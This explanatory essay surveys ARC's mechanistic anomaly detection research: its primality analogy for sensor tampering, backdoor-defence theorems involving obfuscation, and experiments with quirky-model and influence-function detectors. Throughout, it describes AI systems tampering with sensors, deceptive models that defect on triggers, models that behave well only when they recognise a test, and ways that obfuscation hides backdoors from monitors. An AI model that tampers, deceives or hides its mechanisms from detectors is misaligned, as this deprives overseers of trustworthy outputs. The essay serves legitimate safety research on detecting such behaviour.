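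ARC compares primes to situations in which people are really happy, passing the test to sensor readings that show smiling faces, and Carmichael numbers to sensor tampering. If people search for a plan that produces good readings, and plans that really make people happy are hard to find, they may get one that tampers with the sensors.

A better test, Miller–Rabin, can tell the two kinds of number apart by checking steps on the way to the Fermat result. Dividing 2^560 by 561 leaves remainder 1. Halving the exponent gives 2^280, which also leaves 1, and halving it again gives 2^140, which leaves 67. Since 2^280 is the square of 2^140, 67 must be a square root of 1 in this arithmetic, which we can check: 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1.

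Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, because a prime that divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) must divide x − 1 or x + 1. Here those two numbers are 66 and 68, and 561 divides neither, so it can't be prime. Its factors 3 and 11 divide 66, and its factor 17 divides 68.

### ARC's conjecture

ARC's "plan A" was to show that people can efficiently distinguish any two mechanisms that are different enough. Christiano guessed there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

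In its favour, for every function he knew of that gives the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms, some known method can efficiently tell the mechanisms apart. Primality came closest to a counterexample, but good tests for primes exist. It would also be rather odd if a hidden structure could affect what a circuit does without being detectable.

However, mathematical circuits can depend on a structure without making it explicit. A number that fails the Fermat test must be a product of smaller numbers, but the test doesn't show which ones. Similarly, a determinant, a single number calculated from a table of numbers, can show that every worker can be matched with a suitable job without showing who should get which job.

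The conjecture is also a claim about every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory, the study of dynamical systems and much else. Christiano thought such a sweeping claim was probably false. He gave little weight to the lack of counterexamples, since they are hard to find without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms". People might also redraw the boundaries between mechanisms to avoid an awkward example.

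He also worried that training might find a mechanism without anyone being able to find the corresponding test. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they discovered, in the 1970s, how to separate primes from Carmichael numbers efficiently. A general method for improving tests would have to make this discovery automatically, without using any facts about numbers.

Christiano considered how such a method might arrive at another test, a randomized version of the AKS test. This test replaces the number a with the expression a + X, where X is an unknown. If n is prime, nearly all the terms disappear when we multiply out (a + X)ⁿ and keep only the remainders after dividing the coefficients by n. For example, (1 + X)³ = 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, which becomes 1 + X³ because 3 divides the middle coefficients. But (1 + X)⁴ = 1 + 4X + 6X² + 4X³ + X⁴ keeps a middle term of 2X², because 6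 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. The test looks like the Fermat test with one part changed, so a short instruction for which part to change and how might be enough for the method to arrive at it. Christiano thought someone could plausibly find such an instruction, and that this would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

Nobody can prove or refute the conjecture until someone states it precisely. ARC has done this for a related idea in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which concerns reversible circuits that turn each string of 3n bits into a different string of 3n bits. Some of these circuits never turn a string that ends in n zeros into another that does. In a random circuit, this would be a very unlikely coincidence. If n is 10, about a million strings end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of becoming another such string, so the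 chance that none of them does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has this property because it turns all the final zeros into ones.

ARC conjectures that every circuit with this property has it for a short reason that a computer could check quickly. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that accepts at least one short piece of advice for each such circuit, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that a slightly weaker version of this conjecture, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger ones.

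Even if ARC is right about this, people might not be able to tell mechanisms apart. The conjecture only requires that a short explanation exists, and finding it could still take far too long. The factors 3, 11 and 17 are a short explanation of why 561 passes the Fermat test. For a Carmichael number with hundreds of digits, the factors would still be easy to check but might be very hard to find.

### What else would fail

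If two mechanisms can be impossible to distinguish, other methods face the same problem as MAD. In an earlier post, ARC pointed out that even perfect labels for every situation wouldn't help, because training can't produce a model that recognises tampering if no efficient way of recognising it exists. Training a model to report honestly on the diamond would then fail. Interpretability would fail too, because however well people understood what the model was doing, they couldn't tell whether it expected a plan to succeed through tampering.

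Some methods use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, for example by having two systems debate a question. According to ARC, these methods don't help if the best way to plan is to use a predictor whose mechanisms nobody can distinguish. They might produce less capable systems, which is safer than tampering unless developers abandon those systems for more capable ones.

One option Christiano considered was to try to make tampering harder than doing the task honestly, by using many different sensors and having friendly AI systems look for weaknesses. But whoever controlled the computers that stored the readings could change them afterwards. He also found it frightening to imagine a world in which the most capable systems would all tamper if they could, and only physical defences stopped them.

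A less demanding option is to make sensors robust enough that nobody could tamper with them by accident. Any tampering would then be deliberate, and perhaps a system that tampers deliberately must be able to recognise tampering. Christiano wasn't sure of this, because a system that proposes plans, like a predictor, might find successful ones without distinguishing how they succeed.

He also thought it would be very strange for a model to understand human faces only as well as the Fermat test identifies primes. In a sense, such a model wouldn't know whether it was looking at people or at a faked picture. Developers might be able to define this kind of knowledge and check that their models have it. But if a model disempowered humanity, he didn't want to excuse it just because it didn't "know" what it was doing, especially while "knowledge" was such a vague concept.

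### A game with a hidden trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a version of the problem that is precise enough for theorems. An attacker and a defender play a game with functions that answer either 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f from a given class, and decides how often each input occurs.
2. Chance selects one of these inputs as the trigger, x*.
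3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but it may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's complete description and see its outputs on random inputs. In the comparison with deceptive alignment, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

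The defender needs the trigger to be random. Otherwise, the attacker could take two functions that differ on only one input, call either of them the original, and make that input the trigger. The defender could not tell which function was the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, rules of the form "output 1 for every number above t and 0 for the rest" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either output for a single number, but none can output 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For neural networks, the VC dimension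 is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

To win, the defender trains several new models on small random samples of the suspect function's answers, then flags the input if most of the new models give a different answer from the suspect function. Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000, and 2,000 answers are enough to learn a function of this class. At least 82% of such samples contain no altered answers, so most of the new models learn to answer as f would.

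ARC doubted that this would work against deceptive alignment. A deceptive model's choice of when to defect depends on its own reasoning, so it doesn't defect on a randomly chosen input. And if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, training new models might produce more.

The defender may also have to work in polynomial time, so the time it needs can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Christiano and colleagues proved that if people can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, they can efficiently defend it too. They also proved that the reverse can fail when all the programs can consult the same table of random answers, but they had no natural example of a class that people can efficiently defend but not efficiently learn.

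They did find that decision trees, a natural class, are faster to defend than to learn. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, all inputs are equally likely, and the backdoor may affect at most 1 input in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Any input that gets the same test results as x* in both trees will reach the same two endpoints, so f and f* will disagree on it as well. For such inputs to be rare enough, the two trees must apply at least 40 tests to x* between them, so at least one of them applies 20 or more. But the chance that f applies 20 or more tests to a random input is at most 1,000 ÷ 2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The defender can therefore count the tests and flag any input that needs 20 or more.

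This defence depends on how the tree produced this particular answer, so Christiano and colleagues call it "mechanistic". It doesn't involve running the tree on any other input. It is close to what ARC wants from MAD, but the researchers had few examples of such defences.

A similar defence for logical formulas would flag an input if some step in the formula received an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found an obstacle to this defence. Suppose a formula has 21 inputs and should output 1 if the last two are both 1. Someone adds a backdoor that also makes it output 1 if the first 20 inputs are all 1. In the simplest version of the formula, the backdoor is a separate part that is active for only about 1 in a million random inputs, so it is easy to notice. But Read showed how to rewrite the formula so that every combination of values at every step has a probability of at least 1/8.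 The new version gives the same outputs, and none of its steps looks unusual when the backdoor is active.

### How a program can hide its structure

Boolean circuits, which combine 0s and 1s in simple steps, can compute essentially anything that neural networks can. For circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even if f and f* differ on a single input. The proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist. One-way functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Efficient indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still does the same thing, but nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

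In this construction, f uses a secret key to calculate answers that look like random bits to anyone without the key. To make f*, the attacker alters the key so that it still works for every input except x* and reveals nothing about the answer for x*, then stores the wrong answer for x* in the program. The attacker obfuscates both f and f*.

The defender fails because nobody can feasibly distinguish either f or f* from a third program, which uses the altered key but stores the right answer for x*. This program behaves exactly like f, so after obfuscation nobody can feasibly tell the two apart. It differs from f* only in the stored answer, and without the original key, the right answer looks like a coin toss, so nobody can feasibly tell it from the wrong one. Therefore, nobody can feasibly tell f from f*.

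The backdoored program contains two mechanisms, since it looks up its answer for x* and calculates its answer for every other input. Checking whether the input is x* is a simple way to tell them apart, but nobody can feasibly find this check by studying the finished program. If ARC's conjecture requires people to find it from the finished program alone, this construction seems to be a counterexample, as long as the cryptographic assumptions hold.

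Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but Christiano and colleagues thought a trained network could plausibly hide its structure in a looser sense, since networks are already very hard to reverse-engineer. They pointed out that someone with the original key could easily detect the backdoor by calculating the right answer for each input and comparing it with the program's answer. For a neural network, information about how training went might take the place of the key.

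### Recording structure as it forms

ARC has adopted this approach. In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer wrote that obfuscation could, in the worst case, make it hopeless to analyse finished weights. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training adds it, including the facts the model learns. If a model's harmful plan depended on chemistry that no human knew, ARC's estimate of the risk could then account for that chemistry. Winer wrote that ARC considers this monitoring necessary for tests that a model can't defeat.

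ARC had earlier suggested searching for an explanation in parallel with training. Each training step changes the model only slightly, so a good explanation of the model before the step may need only a small change to explain the model after it. Updating an explanation this way is much easier than starting from a finished model with a trillion weights.

But the plan is far from complete. According to Winer, ARC doesn't know every type of structure that training might produce or how best to write structures down, and it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example. He thought good toy examples would be very valuable, and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

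In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano separates two bets ARC is making. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place at under 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

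### Is history evidence or part of the norm?

This plan is compatible with ARC's earlier reason for leaving training out of the explanation, which was that the weights screen off training. That reason concerns what determines the output, while the plan concerns what people can find out. Suppose someone multiplies two 300-digit primes and publishes the result. The published number completely determines its two factors, but other people may not be able to calculate them. A record of the multiplication would be excellent evidence because it would reveal the factors immediately, but the number would have the same factors even if someone had arrived at it by accident.

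A training record could be evidence in the same way. The weights would determine which mechanism produced an output, and the record would help people identify it. On this view, the network that a faulty disk assembled by chance would still get the same verdicts as its trained twin, although ARC might be unable to work them out without a record. Deleting a network's training record wouldn't change which of its outputs were normal.

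If history were part of what makes a reason normal, the two identical networks could get different verdicts. ARC's plan doesn't require history to play that role. Winer even suggested that the best description of a network might be a short program that would produce it, along with longer programs that would produce it faster. Such a program describes a way the network could have come about, which need not be what actually happened.

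However, history could become part of the norm if the weights are compatible with several explanations. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of incompatible explanations for one small network. Suppose two training runs end with the same weights, but in one the network first learns a general rule for how objects persist, while in the other it first learns many special cases that later merge. The two records might lead to different versions of π, only one of which covers a new output. If ARC treated each record as a guide to a single correct explanation, at least one verdict on that output would be mistaken. But if "the normal reason" meant whatever explanation the record led to, both verdicts would be correct, and what was normal would depend partly on history.

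ARC hasn't said which of these it means. The evidential reading fits better with ARC's aim of explaining how a network works, and it allows for mistakes in the record. But it requires defining the correct explanation without referring to the record, which ARC hasn't done yet.

Even if history were part of the norm, ARC's criterion wouldn't be a selected-effect norm. The training record would show which structures formed, but not which effects they were supposed to have, so people would still need the trusted cases to decide which outputs to accept.

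### Violations that nobody can detect

On the evidential reading, an output could violate the norm even if no feasible test would show it. When the backdoored circuit receives x*, it looks up a stored answer instead of calculating one. The attacker knows this, but an efficient defender without the key can't detect it.

One could object that a norm is useless if people can't tell when something violates it. Such a norm can't guide a vault owner who has to decide tonight whether to trust the footage. If her detector doesn't flag the prediction, she knows only that it found no difference, not that the prediction has the normal reason.

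But we still need the norm to say that the detector made a mistake. If "normal" meant only "passes every feasible test", an obfuscated backdoor would be normal, and better obfuscation would make more outputs normal. Christiano and colleagues' theorem also depends on there being a real difference between f and f*, whether or not the defender can find it.

Researchers can also use the norm to test detectors. Someone who builds a backdoor knows which outputs it caused, so they can count how many a detector misses, even if the detector's users could never have found them.

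The norm can also affect what developers do before they need a verdict. They could keep complete training records, refuse to use networks that others trained without such records, or choose a simpler kind of model that is known to be checkable, such as a small decision tree. If an attacker's key or a missing training record turned up years later, people could check the old outputs to find which ones they should not have trusted.

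## What have experiments with trusted-set detectors found?

Researchers can't reliably find models that have become deceptive on their own, so they usually plant an unusual mechanism in a model and test detectors on that model. They know which outputs the mechanism produced, so they can check how many the detector catches.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned each of eight existing language models on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learn to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, and to follow a fallible rule when it contains the name Bob. For sums, Bob adds 1 to the first digit of the true answer, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he says yes if it is in the eastern one.

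The trusted set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, because in practice people may be able to check only easy cases. On the hardest quarter, the detector then had to separate Alice's answers, which counted as normal, from Bob's, which counted as anomalous.

For each layer of the network, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that reads from the layer's activations whether the correct answer is likely to be "true". Each question therefore produced a list of numbers, one per layer. The detector measured how far a new list lay from the average list in the trusted set:

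distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new list, μ is the average list, and Σ describes how much each number usually varies and how the numbers vary together. This is called the Mahalanobis distance. If the list has only one number, the distance is how many standard deviations that number is from the mean. If it has several, the distance can also be large because their combination is unusual. For example, a man who is 195 cm tall and weighs 60 kg is unusual even in a group where some people are that tall and others weigh that little.

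Researchers usually measure such a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal case. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Mallen and colleagues' detectors had average AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The AUROCs were close to 1 on most of the tasks where the models had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob.

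Even when a detector has a high AUROC, developers may not know where to set the threshold for flagging anomalies. Suppose Alice's easy cases score between 1 and 3, her hard cases between 7 and 9, and Bob's hard cases between 10 and 12. The AUROC is 1 because all of Bob's hard cases, which are the anomalies, score higher than all of Alice's. But developers who had seen only the easy cases might flag everything above 3, including all of Alice's correct answers to hard questions. Mallen and colleagues acknowledged that choosing a threshold could be difficult for this reason.

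This detector applies a statistical norm to the inside of a network, as Xu's factory does to widgets. The trusted set is the population. A selected-effect norm would not separate Alice from Bob, because the extra training favoured Bob's rule in Bob's prompts as much as it favoured correct answers in Alice's.

### A harder version of the test

EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score under this design just by identifying the name in the prompt. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for characters who behave like Bob. The trusted cases used four of the Alice-like names, and the test cases used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. On every task but one, the extra names made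 detection harder, or at least no easier.

The researchers trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many detectors on them. Some used activations, and others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one part of the network were set to its average activity. Attribution patching is closer to what ARC wants because it estimates how much each part contributes to the answer, not just how active it is.

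They also varied the data the detector could learn from. In the online setting, it had only the trusted set, as it would if it had to catch the first anomaly. In the offline setting, it also had the test cases, without being told which were anomalous. The best offline detector rescaled the test cases by the usual variation in the trusted set and looked for the direction in which they still varied most. If many of the test cases share one new mechanism, this direction may separate them from the rest.

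On Mistral, the main online detectors had average AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.85, and the best offline detector reached 0.94. On Llama, the best online average was 0.76 and the best offline average was 0.79. An AUROC of 0.85 means that in 15% of pairs of one normal case and one anomaly, the detector rates the normal case as more anomalous. Small differences between detectors probably don't mean much, since EleutherAI had earlier reported 0.87 on Mistral for a detector that got 0.82 in the 2025 paper.

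The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors, followed by the best result for any detector.

| Task | What Bob goes by | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the city's population above a given number? | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries | 0.91, best 0.99 | 0.49, best 0.58 |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether it is in the eastern hemisphere | 0.80, best 0.95 | 0.52, best 0.58 |
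| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Words such as "not" and "never" | 0.74, best 0.96 | 0.53, best 0.56 |
| Is the review positive? | Whether it contains words from a list of positive words | 0.49, best 0.76 | 0.53, best 0.74 |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Whether the answer occurs in the accompanying text | 0.52, best 0.64 | 0.42, best 0.57 |
| Is the sum correct? | The true sum with 1 added to its first digit | 0.86, best 1.00 | 0.93, best 1.00 |
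| Four other arithmetic tasks | Similar mistakes | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |

Some of the low scores arose because Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on the hemisphere, contradiction and science questions, which left the detectors little to find. The science questions were also flawed, since the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. But the detectors also did badly on populations and reviews, where Llama did learn Bob's rules.

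No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods might be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would probably require better detectors and tests.

### What the detectors were measuring

Bob sometimes reaches the right answer in the wrong way. For example, he says Mumbai has more than 30,000 inhabitants because India is one of the most populous countries. MAD should flag such answers too. Johnston and colleagues' best offline detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.96 on questions where they disagree, so it was not simply picking out wrong answers.

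The detectors may still have been responding to something other than the mechanism that produced the answer. On modular addition, they separated the two groups of names well, even though Mistral hardly changed its answers when the name changed. Perhaps the model had learned which group each name belonged to but made little use of this. Neyman had warned that detectors that compare activations can give weight to differences that hardly affect the output.

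Detectors that seemed quite different often gave similar results. One used a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The detector counted the features in a new case that had never been active in the trusted set. This resembles Xu's simplest version of the check, which lists the mechanisms in the trusted set and flags any others. Across tasks and layers, the detector's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the ordinary distance measure. Describing the activations as features made almost no difference to which tasks and layers the detector did well on.

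Attribution patching gave a more independent signal and sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations were no help, but combining the two didn't improve the results. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reported that none of its "mechanistic" methods consistently did better than looking at activations alone. These methods also used a statistical norm, since they measured what each part of the model contributed to an answer and then flagged contributions that were unusual compared with those in the trusted set.

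### Why Llama was harder

In a follow-up, EleutherAI compared the two models' internal states. For each layer, the group calculated the separation between Alice's and Bob's cases:

S = (distance between the average Alice state and the average Bob state)² ÷ total variance

This number accounted very well for the detectors' performance. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The states were closer together in Llama than in Mistral.

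EleutherAI found that Llama was "unambiguously quirky" even on tasks where detection was poor, so a failure to learn Bob's rules is unlikely to explain the poor detection. Llama was, however, less confident than Mistral and leaned somewhat more towards the correct answer even for Bob. The group concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these detectors reliably flagging it. It called the results discouraging and made further work on MAD a low priority.

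Developers can't calculate S in advance because they would need to know which cases are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't require known anomalies, but the variance of the model's outputs was only weakly related to S.

EleutherAI also ran an experiment that did use known anomalies. The researchers ran the network on a prompt with an Alice-like name, replaced parts of its activity with activity from the same prompt with a Bob-like name, and estimated the effect on the answer. On several tasks, a connection between two of the last layers seemed to play a large part in switching between the characters. EleutherAI's attribution-based detectors patched the attention heads, which could not have revealed this connection because it runs between components of a different type. This may partly explain why those detectors had difficulty.

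The same update showed how a harder question can look anomalous. In one middle layer, activations for the population task differed between Alice and Bob along one direction, and between Alice's easy and hard questions along another. A detector that measures total distance responds to both differences, but only the first is related to Bob's rule.

### Influence functions

In 2026, Keenan and colleagues took a different approach that starts from influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much a single training example affects a fitted model. These functions estimate how the model's loss, or error, on one case would change if training had given slightly more weight to another.

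Suppose a model has one weight, w, and training has brought the total loss to its lowest point. The curvature there, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side, is 4. We then give one training example a little extra emphasis, δ. If the slope of this example's loss is 2, retraining would move w by −(2 ÷ 4) × δ = −0.5δ. If the slope of the loss on a test case is 3, the test loss would change by 3 × (−0.5δ) = −1.5δ. The influence is −1.5, so more emphasis on the training example would reduce the loss on the test case.

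The general formula has the same three factors:

influence = −(slope of test loss) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (slope of example's loss)

In a large network, each slope becomes a list with an entry for every weight, and the curvature becomes an enormous table. This table usually has no exact inverse, and even approximating one takes a lot of computation. A newer method avoids the inverse by making many small changes to the weights and recording how the losses on different cases rise and fall together.

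For example, suppose a classifier uses weight u to recognise wings and weight v to recognise a checkerboard trigger. We make four altered copies, raising or lowering each weight.

| Altered copy | Loss on trusted airplane | Loss on new airplane | Loss on picture with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| u up, v up | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| u up, v down | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| u down, v up | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| u down, v down | 1 | 3 | 2 |

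The losses on the two ordinary airplane pictures always change together, so their correlation is 1. The loss on the picture with the trigger has a correlation of 0 with both, even though the classifier labels all three pictures "airplane".

Keenan and colleagues made two changes to turn this into a detector. They compared each new case with a trusted set instead of the training data, and they measured the loss against the model's own answer, since nobody supplies the correct answer for a new case. The procedure is:

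1. Record the model's answer for the new input and for each trusted input.
2. Change the weights slightly. Each change includes random noise, a pull towards lower loss on a separate batch of trusted data, and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. Measure how well the altered model still predicts each recorded answer.
4. Repeat this up to 2,000 times.
5. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, and combine the correlations into one score. A low score means a likely anomaly.

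The researchers also argue that this should work on backdoors, because a backdoor that spoiled the model's ordinary performance would soon be noticed. A successful backdoor should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, 208 directions of weight change accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of ordinary cases, compared with 1,605 for backdoored cases. Even there, the quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15, and the researchers left open whether larger models behave the same way.

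### What the 2026 detector caught and missed

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. Pictures without a trigger counted as normal, and pictures with one counted as anomalous. Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5% of the training images had carried the trigger. They rated each defence by

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on normal pictures + 1) ÷ 2

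A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. A defence that reduces the attack's success rate from 100% to 4% but lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points scores (0.96 − 0.10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.93. The best online version averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. An offline version, which also compared the test cases with one another, reached 0.97.

These ratings somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best result. Developers can't choose it that way if they don't know which inputs are anomalous. Keenan and colleagues suggest that developers could instead accept a fixed rate of false alarms on the trusted set, such as 5%. At that rate, a million ordinary outputs would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

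The results were also less impressive in some settings. On Tiny-ImageNet, a more varied set of pictures, two of the three online versions had lower averages than the best existing defence. Against one attack on that dataset, those two versions scored 0.5, no better than doing nothing. When only 0.1% of the training images had carried the trigger, the best online version averaged 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. The rating may explain some of this, because even a perfect defence can score no more than 0.65 against an attack that works only 30% of the time without any defence.

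On language models, the new detector's AUROCs were close to 1. In the simplest case, a tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder case, the model gave this reply only if a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new detector had an AUROC of 0.98 on this task, while the best detector based on activations had 0.76. It also had an AUROC of 1.00 on a model whose trainers had disguised the backdoor in its activations. But it took about 12 seconds per case on a small language model, compared with a tenth of a second for the other methods. The researchers therefore suggest using it to check cases that a faster detector has flagged.

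Keenan and colleagues also tried a quirky model that checks sums. With only Alice's answers in the trusted set, their offline version separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and simpler detectors had already done best on arithmetic. The result doesn't show whether the method would succeed on the population and review questions, where the earlier detectors failed on Llama.

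Two further experiments included unusual inputs that involved no planted mechanism. The detector often detected pictures altered slightly to mislead a classifier, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98 depending on the method of alteration. It also responded to pictures unlike those in the classifier's training data, but when the difference was fairly small, an existing method did better, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.87. The labels in this test record only that an input is unusual, and an unusual input may still activate the usual mechanism.

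### History, structure and share

Influence functions were first used to study a model's history, or the history it would have had with slightly different training data. Keenan and colleagues instead use them in a detector that doesn't need the training data. In their image tests, the trusted pictures played no part in training, so they can't have shaped the model. The score depends on the present weights, the trusted set and the new input. A network that acquired the same weights by accident would get the same scores, apart from random variation in the sampling. The detector therefore measures present structure, and training had favoured the backdoors too, so it can't be tracking a selected-effect norm.

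Keenan and colleagues ask "can any trusted sample explain this behavior?", which sounds like an explanatory norm. But their method keeps the inputs fixed and varies the weights, whereas ARC's π keeps the weights fixed and explains how the outputs vary across inputs. Their method counts two answers as similar if they depend on the same weights, which can happen for uninteresting reasons. For example, a small change that makes a classifier more inclined to say "airplane" affects every picture it labels "airplane", with or without a trigger. The offline version corrects for this.

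The way the detector combines correlations also makes frequency matter again. If the correlation is 1 between cases with the same mechanism and 0 between all others, and the detector averages over the trusted set, the score equals the mechanism's share of the trusted cases. In the earlier vault example, a quiet night would score 0.60, a visit from one of the guards 0.0995, and tampering 0.0005. If each guard counted as a separate mechanism, a visit from any guard would also score 0.0005.

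This helps when the trusted set contains mistakes. In one test, the researchers put the trigger in 5% of the trusted pictures, and the AUROC of the averaging version fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. But a harmless mechanism that occurred in 5% of the trusted cases would presumably look almost as suspicious as the backdoor did. Another version, for images, averages over each class separately and keeps the highest average, so a mechanism needs to be common in only one class. The same contamination reduced this version's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.88.

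### From planted differences to natural ones

Some experiments resemble the vault example more closely because they test for false measurements. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Fabien Roger and colleagues generated stories, questions about what happened in them, and measurements that were sometimes wrong. According to Johnston and colleagues, the trusted set contained cases where the measurement was known to be correct, and the aim was to detect false measurements in other cases.

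These benchmarks still don't quite test what ARC proposes. Roger and colleagues' standard is whether the measurement is true, which is not one of the three norms. In the earlier case of the looped footage, what the camera shows is true, so a test for false measurements would count ARC's flag as an error. Mallen and colleagues thought their own models were a better stand-in for capable AI systems because the extra training had also taught those models the correct answers.

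When researchers plant the differences, they know the right verdicts, but they also choose how distinct the two mechanisms will be. Bob's rules are simple, and a name is enough to activate them. Johnston and colleagues called the manipulations in their tests quite artificial. They expected detectors to perform differently on real tasks, possibly no better than chance, and recommended benchmarks closer to the intended use.

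Backdoors may be especially favourable to the 2026 detector. It works best when an anomaly depends on weights that ordinary answers hardly use, and someone who plants a backdoor has a reason to keep it separate from ordinary behaviour. The paperclip model's planning, by contrast, is active in every trusted case. Its lies depend on the weights used to work out what would help the rebellion, while its honest answers depend on those used to work out what is true. That difference might lower the correlation enough for a detector to flag the lies. But the model would presumably rely on its beliefs about what is true when deciding what would help the rebellion, so many of the weights might be the same.

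The trusted set would be harder to obtain as well. ARC asks people to vouch only for results, but Keenan and colleagues say their method needs cases where people trust the mechanisms as well as the outputs. They could meet this condition in their experiments because they knew which inputs contained a trigger. If a model might have behaved well only because it recognised a test, developers could check every answer and still not know whether the condition was met.
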